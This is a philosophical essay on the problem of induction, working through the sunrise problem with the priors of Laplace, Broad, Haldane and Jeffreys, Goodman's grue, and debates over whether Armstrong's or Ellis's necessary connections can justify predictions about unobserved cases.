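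De Finetti seems to have claimed no more than this. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), he saw exchangeability as an inductive assumption that a person may or may not make, not as a demand of rationality, and he also studied weaker versions for cases that are alike only within groups. The traveller in Utqiaġvik could use one of these to treat August days as interchangeable with each other, and December days with each other, but not August days with December days. Someone still has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, and the man with two urns puts a boundary at midnight tonight. An astronomer can explain why there should be a boundary at the start of the polar night and none at midnight tonight, but the explanation relies on laws we have learned from days before then.

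## Can past sunrises make an unbroken law probable?

Laplace assumed that mornings are like draws from an urn, that their order makes no difference, and that every possible value for the chance of a sunrise was equally likely at the start. His critics questioned these assumptions. If we grant them, the odds on the next sunrise are 1,826,214 to 1. But the same assumptions give zero probability to a law that the sun will rise every morning without end.

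### Broad's bag of counters

Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, begins with a bag that holds a known number of counters, of which an unknown number are white. Someone draws counters one at a time without replacement, and every counter drawn is white. Broad asks how probable it is that all the counters in the bag are white.

Let *N* be the number of counters and *m* the number drawn. The rule of succession holds for a finite bag, so after *m* white counters the probability that the next is white is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). If it is white, the probability for the one after it is (*m* + 2)/(*m* + 3), and so on until the bag is empty. The probability that all the remaining counters are white is the product of these fractions:

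(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) × (*m* + 2)/(*m* + 3) × … × *N*/(*N* + 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

(*m* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

After we draw ten white counters from a bag of 20, the probability that all 20 are white is 11/21, a little over half. With 1,000 counters in the bag it is about 0.011, and with a million it is about 1 in 90,000. The probability that the *next* counter is white is 11/12 in all three cases. As the number of counters *N* grows without limit, the probability that every counter is white falls to zero, however many we have drawn.

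Laplace's record of 1,826,213 sunrises gives these results:

| Further time without a missed sunrise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9999995 |
| 100 years | 0.98 |
| 4,000 years | 0.56 |
| 5,000 years | 0.50 |
| 1 million years | 0.005 |
| 5 billion years | 1 in a million |
| For ever | 0 |

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of about one half that the sun will keep rising for as long again as we have already seen it rise, however long that record grows. Astronomers expect the sun to last about another five billion years, but the rule gives only a one-in-a-million chance that it will rise every day until then (counting days of their present length).

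Broad compared the laws of nature to the very large bag. Nobody knows how many crows there have been and will be, but people have looked at only a tiny fraction of them. So the probability that all crows are black is "vanishingly small", although the calculation is still modestly useful for predicting the color of the next few.

Broad also thought the bag was too favourable a comparison. The calculation assumes that the hand is equally likely to touch any counter, and that nothing changes the counters between draws. But we might count the same crow twice, crows might change colour, and we cannot observe crows that have not hatched yet. He compared our position to reaching into a bag much deeper than our arm can reach, with a rigid partition between our hand and the future cases. If the counters we can reach are no evidence about those behind the partition, the law is even less probable.

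All future sunrises are behind the partition. On Broad's reasoning, if past sunrises give no information about them, the probability that the sun rises on every one of the next *r* days is only 1/(*r* + 1), which is 1/2 for tomorrow alone. The man with two urns in the previous section gave the same answer. The problem is worse for events than for crows, because the next crow we see may already have been alive for us to see sooner, but nobody could have seen tomorrow's sunrise before tomorrow.

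In the 1918 paper, Broad said that without the laws of probability Hume would have won the argument, and he doubted whether even those laws were enough to justify induction. Broad (1920) repeated in *The Relation between Induction and Probability* that the laws of probability cannot justify strong belief in a law, or even in a prediction a few steps ahead, unless we add some proposition about nature.

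### De Morgan's acceptance and Keynes's report

Others had reached the result long before Broad. According to Zabell, critics had treated it as a fatal defect since at least 1842, when the German philosopher J. J. Fries raised it. De Morgan accepted it, writing in 1838 that experience never makes it probable that the future will match the past for all time. In his view, the laws of nature give us grounds to expect only "a definite and limited continuance" of the things that seem most stable.

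In 1847 De Morgan gave an example in which we have examined 100 instances and 1,000 remain. The odds are then 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing with the first hundred. He admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but thought it as rational as anything else in the theory. He explained the conflict by saying that our notions do not come from counting alone, because wide experience has already persuaded us that uniform laws govern nature. With that belief, a single instance of something new convinces us as much as many would without it.

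This explains why people are more confident than the formula allows, but it does not justify their confidence. "Uniform laws govern nature" is itself a claim about every case, so if counting cannot make such claims probable, De Morgan needs another account of how experience made this one probable.

Other writers thought the result absurd. As an example, Zabell cites a 1921 passage in which Keynes reported that a German philosopher named Bobeck had used Laplace's record to calculate the probability that the sun would rise every day for the next 4,000 years. Bobeck's answer was no more than 2/3. Zabell recalculated the probability as 0.56, which seems even more absurd.

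For the sun itself, De Morgan's conclusion is right, since the sun will not rise for ever. It is harder to accept for claims that might really have no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When the paper appeared in 2023, nobody had proved the conjecture, but computers had confirmed it for every even number up to four billion billion. By Laplace's method its probability would still be exactly zero. (The numbers checked are hardly a fair selection, since they are all at the small end of an endless list, as if Broad's hand could reach only the mouth of the bag.)

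### The law starts at zero

The fault is in the prior. A bag of *N* counters can contain from 0 to *N* white ones. If these *N* + 1 possibilities are equally probable, "every counter is white" starts with probability 1/(*N* + 1). Drawing *m* counters, all white, multiplies that probability by *m* + 1. For a million counters, ten white draws therefore raise it only from about 1 in a million to about 11 in a million.

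Laplace's uniform prior gives the same result for an endless series. It gives a probability of 0.01 that the sun's chance of rising lies between 0.99 and 1, and one in a million that it lies between 0.999999 and 1. The probability that it is exactly 1 is zero, and no observations can raise a prior of zero. Johnson's more general rule has the same consequence for every value of *k*.

So a prior that seems to express complete ignorance actually expresses certainty that the law is false. Zabell concludes that the classical objection fails, because any law we do not rule out in advance becomes more probable with every confirming instance. The woman with the unknown coin did not rule out that it had two heads, so ten heads in a row could make her almost certain that it did.

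Popper thought that a law should have a prior probability of zero. Lee and Pawitan (2020) report in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* that he used this as an argument against inductive probability, since no evidence can raise a prior of zero. They reply that anyone who assigns a law zero is claiming to know that it is false. Popper also argued that scientists want theories that say a great deal, and that the more a theory says, the less likely it is to be true. That is a good reason to assign a low prior, which evidence can raise, but not a prior of zero.

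### Wrinch, Jeffreys and Haldane

Within a year of Broad's paper, Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician, and Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, suggested giving the law a share of the prior probability to itself. Jeffreys later wrote that the low confidence Laplace's rule gives to a long run "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out what this does to the rule of succession:

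1. Give the law "the sun rises every day" a prior of 1/2. Spread the other 1/2 evenly over all the chances from 0 to 1, as Laplace did.
2. If the law is true, the probability of *n* sunrises in a row is 1. If it is false, the probability is Laplace's 1/(*n* + 1).
3. So the law's posterior is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).
4. The sun can fail tomorrow only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). In that case Laplace's rule gives another 1/(*n* + 2) for a failure. So the probability of no sunrise tomorrow is 1/(*n* + 2)².

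The fraction in step 3 is the same as Laplace's, but it is now the probability that the sun will *always* rise. After ten sunrises, the law has a probability of 11/12, and the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is 1 in 144, compared with 1 in 12 under Laplace's rule. After Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is about 3 in 10 trillion.

It is easy to confuse the probability of the law with that of the next case. Even the abstract of *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* gives the formula for the next case as the probability of the law. Haldane made a slip of his own. For a law with any prior *q*, the chance of a failure next time is

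(1 − *q*)/((*n* + 2)(*nq* + 1)),

but he left out the 1 − *q* at the top. Without it, even a person who was certain of the law would have to expect an occasional exception.

"The sun never rises" is also a law, and someone who gives "always" its own share of the prior might want to do the same for "never". For a finite set of cases, Jeffreys in 1933 put a third of the prior on each of these laws and a third on everything in between. If we keep half the prior for the cases in between and split the other half equally between the two laws, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is 2/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)), or about 6 in 10 trillion. The first sunrise refutes "never", so including it makes little difference after that.

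### How much the prior matters

In terms of odds, step 3 means that *n* sunrises multiply any initial odds on the law by *n* + 1. This multiplier is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the record's probability under the law to its probability under the rival. For Laplace's record, it is 1,826,214.

| Prior for "the sun always rises" | Posterior | Chance of no sunrise tomorrow | Probability of 4,000 more unbroken years |
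|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.9999995 | 3 in 10 trillion | 0.9999998 |
| 1 in a million | 0.65 | 1.9 in 10 million | 0.84 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002 | 5.5 in 10 million | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 in 10 million | 0.56 |

A person who starts by giving the law a one-in-a-million probability ends up thinking it more likely than not, so a bold law can become probable. But someone who starts at one in a billion reasons just as correctly from the same sunrises and still thinks the law almost certainly false.

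The posterior also depends on what the person expects if the law is false. In the previous section, a person who counted unbroken years instead of days behaved like someone who had begun with 364 sunrises already counted. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* implies that, for that person, the record multiplies the law's odds by only about 5,000. If the law's probability starts at one in a million, it then ends at about 0.005 instead of 0.65. The record supports the law less because this person would have expected the sun to rise nearly every day even if the law were false.

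The economist F. Y. Edgeworth, reviewing Keynes's book in 1922, said that a generalization must have some initial probability "obtained from some other source than the instances examined". This is very close to Hume's complaint. Wrinch and Jeffreys removed the absurdity that Broad had found by showing that repetition *can* make a law probable. They did not show that it must, because we do not learn the initial probability from sunrises.

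### Rises until tonight, then stops

So far the law's only rivals have been hypotheses that give the sun a fixed chance of not rising each morning. A long record of sunrises is strong evidence against most of those. Now suppose someone proposes a different rival, that the sun has risen every day up to and including today but will never rise again.

To find the posteriors, we multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the record. Both "always" and "until tonight" gave it a probability of 1. So if *A* and *B* are any two hypotheses that entail the evidence *E*,

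P(*A* given *E*)/P(*B* given *E*) = P(*A*)/P(*B*).

If "always" was 500 times as probable as "until tonight" before anyone had seen a sunrise, it is still exactly 500 times as probable. The sunrises since then have made both more probable relative to the fixed-chance hypotheses.

Even a small prior for the new rival, "until tonight", greatly raises the chance of no sunrise tomorrow. Suppose a person gives a prior of 1/2 to "always", 1/1000 to "until tonight" and the rest to Laplace's fixed chances. After 1,826,213 sunrises, "always" has a probability of 0.998 and "until tonight" 0.002, so the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is about 1 in 500. Haldane's figure of 3 in 10 trillion therefore depends on giving "until tonight" a prior close to zero, since even 1.5 in 10 trillion would double it.

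Past sunrises do refute some hypotheses on which the sun rises only until a certain date. This morning's sunrise refuted "until last night", and tomorrow's would refute "until tonight". Over the centuries, "always" has therefore become more probable relative to these hypotheses as a group, but not relative to those whose date has not arrived, which are the ones that matter to someone deciding what to expect. Someone who believes that the sun *must* rise faces a similar rival hypothesis, that the necessity holds only until tonight.

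Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, quote Popper's verdict that this result is "shattering". They adapt his example about swans. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are black except those in Raleigh, North Carolina, which are white. If we look only in Raleigh, no number of white swans will favour the first hypothesis over the second. We could tell the two apart by looking at swans elsewhere, but we can't observe tomorrow's sunrise in advance.

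Popper's other example was Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he thought fitted the evidence of 1917 equally well. That is doubtful, because Einstein had already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, and Newton's theory had not. As in this case, scientists usually choose between rival theories by finding an observation that the theories predict differently. But "always" and "until tonight" make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far.

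### Grue

Goodman's "grue" (green if observed before a certain date, otherwise blue) raises the same problem without mentioning a change. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that emeralds examined before the date are green, so observing them does not change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities.

Haldane's remedy supports the opposite prediction equally well. Every day so far has also "conformed" in the sense of the previous section, which requires a sunrise on each day before midnight tonight and none afterwards. If we give the law "every day conforms" a prior of 1/2 and follow Haldane's four steps, its probability rises to 0.9999995, and we should be almost certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The mathematics is the same for both laws, so anyone who uses it to predict a sunrise must already have decided that "the sun rises every day" deserves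 the large prior and "every day conforms" doesn't.

One obvious reply is that the definitions of "conforms" and "grue" mention a date, and those of "rises" and "green" don't. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start with. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before the date, or green and not observed before it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before the date, and bleen otherwise", so to that person the definition of our word mentions a date. Goodman proposed that we should project the words that people have successfully projected many times before, which he called entrenched. This describes our practice well, but it takes past success as a guide to which predictions to trust, and Hume asked what justifies that.

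Another reply is to use a prior that favours hypotheses with short computer programs. A program that predicts a sunrise every day is shorter than one that also has to store the date of the last sunrise. Picking out one day among nearly two million takes about 21 binary digits. If each extra digit halves the prior, "until tonight" starts about two million times less probable than "always". This prior seems sensible and gives roughly the right kind of answer, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language built on "conforms", the program for "always rises" would have to store the date.

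So these priors can favor "always", and most people would call that preference reasonable. Past sunrises cannot supply it, because they fit both hypotheses equally well.

Popper responded by giving up the idea that evidence makes laws probable. He held that scientists should propose bold theories and test them severely, and that a theory that survives is "corroborated" but no more probable. This does not help someone who has to plan for tomorrow, because the theory that the sun will always rise and the theory that it will stop rising after today have passed the same tests.

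### Popper and Miller's proof

In 1983 Popper and David Miller, a British philosopher, published a more general argument that probability cannot support induction. Given a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, they divided *H* into two parts, "*H* or *E*" and "*H* or not *E*", which together are equivalent to *H*. Since *E* entails "*H* or *E*", they took "*H* or not *E*" to be the part that goes beyond the evidence. They proved that *E* lowers the probability of that part, except in trivial cases, and concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive.

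The woman with the coin illustrates this. Let *H* be "the coin has two heads" and *E* be "the first toss lands heads". Before the toss, the probability of "*H* or not *E*" is 3/4, which is 1/2 for a two-headed coin plus 1/4 for an ordinary coin that lands tails. After she sees a head, "*H* or not *E*" is true only if the coin has two heads, which now has a probability of 2/3. So the probability of that part has fallen from 3/4 to 2/3, although the probability of *H* has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

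The arithmetic is correct, but several philosophers and statisticians rejected the interpretation. "*H* or not *E*" is a strange choice for what goes beyond the evidence, since a tail on the first toss would have made it true. The woman wants to know whether the *second* toss will land heads. The first head does not entail that it will, but it raises the probability from 3/4 to 5/6, and Popper and Miller's proof does not show that this increase is an illusion. The argument from equal fit is a stronger objection, because it applies to the prediction itself.

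### Lee: complete confidence

Some statisticians have tried to avoid choosing a prior. Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, replaces probability with "confidence", a quantity that comes from the same calculations as the confidence intervals in opinion polls. For each possible value of the chance of a sunrise, Lee calculates the probability of getting at least as many sunrises as people have seen. He takes this probability as the confidence that the true chance is no higher than that value.

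If the chance of a sunrise each day is θ, the probability of *n* sunrises in *n* days is θ^*n*. Treating this as the total confidence that the chance is at most θ gives a confidence of *n*/(*n* + 1) in another sunrise and zero in the law, which is little better than Laplace's result. Lee then counts failures instead. There have been none, and the probability of *at least* zero failures is 1, whatever the chance of failure. The same method therefore puts all the confidence on a failure chance of exactly zero. Lee concludes that, if the model is right, we can have complete confidence, a value of 1, that the sun will rise for ever.

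Lee finds it "a little disturbing" that the answer depends on which outcome we count. He prefers to count failures because the method then settles on the truth in the long run. We accept a true law from the start and never have to give it up, while a false law will eventually fail and our confidence in it will drop to zero.

The price is that confidence comes far too early. As Lee and Pawitan point out, a single sunrise is enough. By the same method, a new coin that lands heads on its first toss deserves complete confidence that it will always land heads. A coin with a 0.999 chance of heads would keep us completely confident of a falsehood for about 1,000 tosses on average. (Johnson's rule would do the same with *k* set at zero.)

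Lee also equates "the sun rises for ever" with a long-run frequency of 1, but these are different claims. If the sun failed to rise on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on, it would fail infinitely often, yet the frequency of sunrises would still approach 1.

### Costa: coherence in place of certainty

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that Lee's confidence is a rule for acting, not a degree of belief. We can follow it by acting as if the law were true until an exception appears, but it gives us no reason to believe the law. Costa prefers the approach of the American physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information. On this view, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) describes our information about tomorrow, not a property of the sun. After 10,000 sunrises it is 0.9999, and if the sun failed to rise we would revise it by the same rule. Costa thinks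 that Hume's question disappears once we ask only that our beliefs be consistent with one another and with the evidence.

This has two difficulties. First, Costa endorses the rule that we should never give a claim about the world a probability of 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change our minds. But the uniform prior behind (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives the law a probability of 0. Costa calls the share of prior probability that Jeffreys gives the law arbitrary. Its size may be arbitrary, but the rule requires it to be greater than 0. Second, consistency permits too much. The man with two urns has consistent beliefs, and so does a person who gives "every day conforms" a prior of 1/2.

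### Martin and colleagues: possibility in place of probability

Martin and colleagues also do without a prior, but they come to a more cautious conclusion than Lee. They give each possible chance of a sunrise a *possibility* between 0 and 1, which measures how well it fits the record:

1. Score every possible result by how probable a given chance makes it, compared with the chance that would fit that result best.
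2. Add up the probabilities, under the given chance, of all the results that score no better than the one people actually observed. The total is the possibility of that chance.
3. The possibility of a broader hypothesis is the highest possibility of any chance that would make it true.
4. The support for a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its being false.

After ten sunrises in ten days, for example, the hypothesis that the chance of a sunrise lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42. It has no support, because some values outside that range fit the record better.

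The law "the chance is exactly 1" is fully possible, since it fits an unbroken record perfectly. But chances very slightly below 1 are fully possible too. After ten sunrises, every chance above about 0.963 is fully possible, and after Laplace's record, so is any chance of failure up to about 1 in 5 million each morning. So the possibility that the law is false is 1, and the law's support is 0. In effect, the method places the law's probability only somewhere between 0 and 1, however many sunrises there have been.

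Martin and colleagues estimate the chance of the next sunrise with the estimate whose worst expected error is smallest. It has no simple formula. They plotted it for records of up to 30 days, and in that range it generally lies between Laplace's (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and (*n* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1), which comes from another prior that Jeffreys recommended. If that pattern continues, the chance of no sunrise after Laplace's record is between 2.7 and 5.5 in 10 million.

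| Approach | Chance of no sunrise tomorrow | "The sun always rises" |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's uniform prior, which Costa keeps | 5.5 in 10 million | 0 |
| Haldane, with half the prior on the law | 3 in 10 trillion | 0.9999995 |
| Lee, counting sunrises | 5.5 in 10 million | 0 |
| Lee, counting failures | 0 | 1 |
| Martin and colleagues | 2.7 to 5.5 in 10 million, if the pattern holds | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

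All of these figures come from the same 1,826,213 sunrises and assume that the chance of a sunrise is the same every morning. That assumption excludes the hypothesis "until tonight" before the calculation starts. Lee says that his confidence holds only if the model does, and Martin and colleagues say that their model does not allow the experiment to change from one trial to the next. Under their rules, a hypothesis outside the model gets a possibility of 0. If we add "until tonight" to the model, its possibility becomes 1, the same as that of "always", because it fits the record perfectly.

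## Do necessary connections settle what unobserved things will do?

"The sun always rises" and "the sun rises every day until tonight" fit the record of sunrises equally well, so counting sunrises won't help anyone choose between them. Necessitarians, who believe in necessary connections, might reason that if the sun has risen every day because it had to, it will have to rise tomorrow. Armstrong and Ellis both claimed that necessary connections help with the problem of induction, and that the problem defeats Humeans, who think nature contains regularities but no necessary connections. Beebee argues that necessitarians are no better placed than Humeans.

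She begins with what the philosopher Simon Blackburn calls "inductive vertigo", the fear that the order we have seen so far has been luck and that everything could fall apart in the next ten minutes. Someone who already believes in permanent necessary connections will not feel this fear, but neither will a Humean who already believes that nature is regular for all time. To cure the fear, necessitarians have to give a reason to believe in permanent connections without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

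### "So far" and "for all time"

Armstrong inferred a law connecting F with G as the best explanation of why all the observed F's have been G, and then applied it to the F's that nobody has observed. Beebee accepts, for the sake of argument, that inference to the best explanation is a good way to reason. She even accepts that if all F's, past and future, are G, and no deeper regularity accounts for it, then a necessary connection is the best explanation. But until we have answered Hume, we know only that the *observed* F's have been G. Two hypotheses would explain that:

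- F and G have been necessarily connected so far.
- F and G are necessarily connected for all time.

Only the permanent connection has any consequences for the next F, and Beebee sees no reason why it would explain the observed cases any better. The best explanation of two facts together need not be the best explanation of either one alone. If a restaurant is shut on Monday and on every other day of the month, it has probably gone out of business. If we know only that it was shut on Monday, it probably closes on Mondays.

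So anyone who infers a permanent connection from the observed cases assumes that the connection will last. That assumption is inductive, and Armstrong wanted his argument to justify induction.

Predicting a sunrise relies on the conservation of angular momentum, among other laws. A physicist might conclude from centuries of experiments that spinning bodies keep their spin by necessity unless something acts on them. All those experiments took place before tonight, and a necessity that lasted only until tonight would have produced the same results.

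"Connected so far" and "connected for all time" are unusual rivals, because both can be true. If the connection will last forever, it has also held so far, but it could have held so far and still end next week. "Connected so far" therefore can't be less probable than "connected for all time", just as "the sun will rise tomorrow" can't be less probable than "the sun will rise every day".

### Could a necessity run out?

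Armstrong argued that the universals F and G cannot stand in a relation at one time and not at another, because they are exactly the same things in all their instances.

Beebee replies that Armstrong thought the connection contingent, since F and G could have existed without it. She compares F and G to two mountains. Everest is taller than K2, but movements of the Earth's crust could one day reverse that. She admits that the comparison is imperfect, because one of the mountains would have to change its height, and universals don't change. Psillos (2017), in *Induction and Natural Necessities*, answers this difficulty by pointing out that Armstrong's connection is an external relation, which means that it does not depend on what F and G are like in themselves. Distance is also an external relation, since two coins can move apart without either coin changing. If the natures of F and G settled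 whether they were connected, the connection would hold in every possible world that contained them, and Armstrong denied that it does.

Beebee also imagines God gluing F to G at the beginning of time and removing the glue a few billion years later. Armstrong's theory doesn't seem to rule this out.

Someone might object that a connection that can lapse is not necessary. Beebee is willing to reserve the word for permanent connections. But there could then be another relation, which guarantees that every F before a certain date is G and guarantees nothing about later Fs, and we would have to find out which of the two we had discovered. Definitions ran into the same difficulty. If only permanent connections count as necessary, then necessary connections last, but it is harder to show that a given connection is necessary.

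Armstrong's theory also left room for time limits. He allowed that different "cosmic epochs" might have different laws. In that case, a permanent relation would connect G with being F in a particular epoch. He also distinguished "iron" laws, which have no exceptions, from "oaken" laws, under which F's are G unless some further factor interferes. Beebee asks why a date could not be such a factor. She grants that a date does not look like a genuine universal, but doubts that a sceptic must accept that only universals can interfere.

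Psillos argues that the connection between smallpox and death has lapsed, since smallpox led to death before vaccination and eradication and now doesn't, although smallpox itself has not changed. This is a poor example, because the disease killed only about three in ten of the people who caught its common form. People have also stopped catching smallpox, but anyone who caught it today would still be in danger, so the example doesn't show that the connection between catching it and dying has ended.

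Even a permanent connection might not settle what unobserved things will do. David Lewis objected that Armstrong had not explained how a relation between two universals could make every F a G. Red is a warmer colour than blue, as Psillos notes, but it doesn't follow that blue appears wherever red does. Lewis joked that calling a relation "necessitation" doesn't give it the power to necessitate, any more than being called Armstrong gives a man mighty biceps. Backmann (2022), in *Necessarily the Old Riddle Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, agrees with Beebee on time limits and also argues that permanent connections would not entail regularities.

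### Is a permanent connection the better explanation?

A defender of Armstrong could concede that a connection might lapse and still argue that a permanent one explains the evidence better because it is simpler. Anyone who thinks the connection will lapse also has to say when, and any date seems arbitrary.

Beebee answers that "connected so far" needs no date either, because it leaves open whether the connection will ever lapse. An explanation can leave things open without being any worse. If someone draws a red ball from a bag of twenty, "All the balls in the bag are red" is a good explanation of why that ball was red, and a list of their exact shades would not improve it. Likewise, if Liverpool have stopped scoring because their striker Fernando Torres is injured, we can explain the results without knowing when he will be back.

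Beebee is right about explanation, but anyone betting on next Saturday's match has to form a view about when Torres will be back. Similarly, a person who accepts "connected so far" still has to divide her belief between a permanent connection and all the connections that lapse on some future date. These hypotheses compete, and only the permanent connection has no arbitrary date. Beebee has granted that simplicity counts in favour of an explanation, so she should also grant that the permanent connection deserves more belief than any single rival that lapses on a given date.

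The sceptic can still ask why simpler explanations are more likely to be true. It is also unclear which hypothesis is simpler. Hatef points out that instead of saying F is connected with G until a certain date, we can say F is permanently connected with being "G until that date". This raises the question of whether we should prefer ordinary predicates to ones with a date built in, which is Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Hatef concludes that a solution to that puzzle would probably give us a reason to prefer ordinary permanent connections. Without a solution, the appeal to simplicity is unsupported.

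The English philosopher John Foster appealed to what we find puzzling. In 1983 he argued that natural necessity best explains why bodies have always behaved as gravity requires, and that we can therefore expect them to go on doing so. In 2004 he considered the idea that the law might hold only for a certain period. He thought such a law "inherently more puzzling" than a permanent one, because we would want to know why one moment should matter so much to the structure of the universe. Unless there is a malicious demon, he thought, nobody could answer that question. (Foster himself believed that laws express the intentions of God, who could presumably intend something for a limited time.)

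Beebee replies that "connected so far" doesn't commit anyone to a special moment, and that we could equally ask why a law holds at all times. We find the change more puzzling because we expect regularities to continue, and the sceptic wants to know what entitles us to expect that. Physicists do treat change and continuation differently in the case of motion, since they need a force to explain why a body speeds up or slows down but not why it keeps moving steadily in a straight line. But they learned this from experience, so it cannot help against someone who doubts that experience is a guide to the future.

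Finally, the hypothesis that the connection is permanent predicts that the regularity will continue, while the hypothesis that it has held so far does not. Scientists usually count predictive power as a merit, but Beebee doubts that it is one in metaphysics, where nobody expects theories to have testable consequences. She adds that a sceptic about prediction will hardly accept it as a reason for belief. In any case, scientists value bold predictions because they can turn out false, and a theory gains support when they don't. So far, the hypothesis of a permanent connection has passed no test that the hypothesis of a connection lapsing tonight would have failed.

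### "Best before" necessity

Castro (2013), in *On Induction*, defends Armstrong against Beebee. He argues that a permanent connection is a better explanation than a time-limited one, and that Armstrong's solution would survive even if the two were equally good. Psillos quotes two of his arguments. The first is that a permanent connection unifies what would otherwise be many temporary ones, each with its own time. The second is that reaching "all F's are G" takes an extra inductive step from a time-limited connection but not from a permanent one.

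Psillos answers that a necessary connection can have a "best before" date without anyone having to specify it. On this conception, a necessary connection is one that may break down. The choice is therefore between thinking of a single connection as breakable or as unbreakable, and there are not many temporary connections to unify. Both views fit the fact that all observed F's have been G.

One might object that a breakable connection does not fully explain an unbroken record, because it could already have broken. Psillos replies that we can add "and it has not broken yet" to the explanation. He thinks this makes it no more complicated than its rival, which adds that the connection is unbreakable. He also thinks that someone who believes in breakable connections can predict that the next F will be G without Castro's extra step, as long as she has no particular reason to think that the connection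 has just broken.

This last reply assumes that the connection will persist. Expecting a breakable connection to hold until something suggests otherwise is already inductive reasoning, and Hume asked what justifies such reasoning. Psillos can accept this, because he isn't a sceptic about induction. He wants to show only that adding necessary connections to our picture of the world does not answer the sceptic.

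Psillos's three main claims are that breakable connections explain the evidence as well as unbreakable ones, that they require no further induction, and that they leave inductive inferences justified. Castro disputes all three in *Best Before Date Necessity* (2019), and he seems to be right about the third. But that doesn't rescue Armstrong's position, because anyone who prefers unbreakable connections to breakable ones also goes beyond what they have observed.

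### Salt, jade and schmelectrons

Ellis's position looks safer than Armstrong's because, for Ellis, an essence cannot lapse. If electrons repel one another by nature, then anything that stops doing so is not an electron. Beebee accepts this but argues that it doesn't settle what the next thing we meet will do. Her argument has two cases, depending on how we use the kind's name.

Suppose "salt" means white, edible crystals with a salty taste. All the salt that people have stirred into water in the right conditions has dissolved, and the best explanation may be that it was all sodium chloride, which dissolves by nature. But other substances could look and taste the same. For centuries people called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" before chemical analysis showed that they were different minerals. So even if every past sample of salt was sodium chloride, the next sample may be something else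 that doesn't dissolve. "The observed samples were sodium chloride" explains the record as well as "all such samples are sodium chloride" does.

Now suppose that "salt" means sodium chloride. Then, if Ellis is right, the law is secure, and all salt dissolves in suitable conditions. But we can no longer be sure that the stuff in the salt cellar tomorrow will be salt. Beebee raises a similar problem for electrons, asking how we know that the next particle will not be a "schmelectron", a new kind of particle that behaves quite differently. A law about all electrons also doesn't imply that there will be any more of them.

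This looks like the trouble with definitions again, since the certainty covers only things that belong to the kind. Essentialists can identify a sample by its composition before they predict that it will dissolve, but to predict what it will do tomorrow, they have to assume that its composition will stay the same. Beebee points out that Ellis's theory makes the natures of kinds unchangeable but doesn't rule out a change in which kinds exist. If the fundamental particles all started behaving differently tomorrow, then on Ellis's view the old kinds would have no members left and new kinds would have replaced them.

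An essentialist might reply that a particular electron could not become anything else, though Ellis was reluctant to claim this. Particles do give way to particles of other kinds, as when a neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Beebee argues that the reply would not help anyway, because an electron that can't change its kind can still cease to exist and leave something else in its place. She imagines a man called Bert, who is essentially a person and so can't become a corpse. Someone could still replace him with a corpse, either by carrying him out of the room and bringing in a dead body or by killing him.

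Ellis could say that neutrons decay in accordance with their nature, and that nothing in the nature of protons allows them to be replaced overnight by something else. He also thought that worlds themselves belong to natural kinds, so a replacement that broke the conservation laws would be impossible in a world whose kind requires conservation. But if such a replacement happened tomorrow, we would have to conclude that our world had never been of that kind. The same doubt therefore applies to the world as a whole, because nobody can know tonight whether it is of that kind.

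After such a change there would be no sunrise, but the essentialist could correctly say that the sun had not broken any law, because it would have ceased to exist and something dark would have taken its place.

### An essence with a Curie point

Psillos goes further than Beebee and questions whether essences have to be permanent. Iron is strongly magnetic at room temperature but loses this property when heated to about 770 °C, its Curie point. Psillos uses this as an analogy, without claiming that magnetism is essential to iron. He suggests that essential properties might also be lost beyond some point, so that a thing could have an essence without having it for ever. Alternatively, a thing's essence might be to behave one way up to a certain point and another way beyond it.

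An essentialist can reply that this example supports constancy. Iron loses its magnetism at the same temperature on any date and becomes magnetic again when it cools, so the Curie point looks like part of its unchanging nature. This seems right, but it doesn't make predictions about tomorrow any safer. A thing with a fixed nature can surprise us in untested conditions, as the freezing of water surprised Hume's Indian prince.

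Ellis held that a law that follows from a thing's nature cannot mention a date. Such a law could still mention a threshold in a physical quantity that changes steadily with time. The faint radiation that fills space, for example, cools as the universe expands, so tomorrow it will be slightly colder than it has ever been. Physicists don't expect this to suddenly stop protons from fusing in the sun, but their reason is that similar changes have made no difference before.

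### What essentialists have to assume

Ellis infers from samples that every member of a kind has a certain property. This inference requires good reasons to think that the property is essential to the kind, and Psillos asks how scientists could get such reasons. If they generalize from samples, they are using induction, and the argument is circular. If they don't, it is unclear why they would still need induction.

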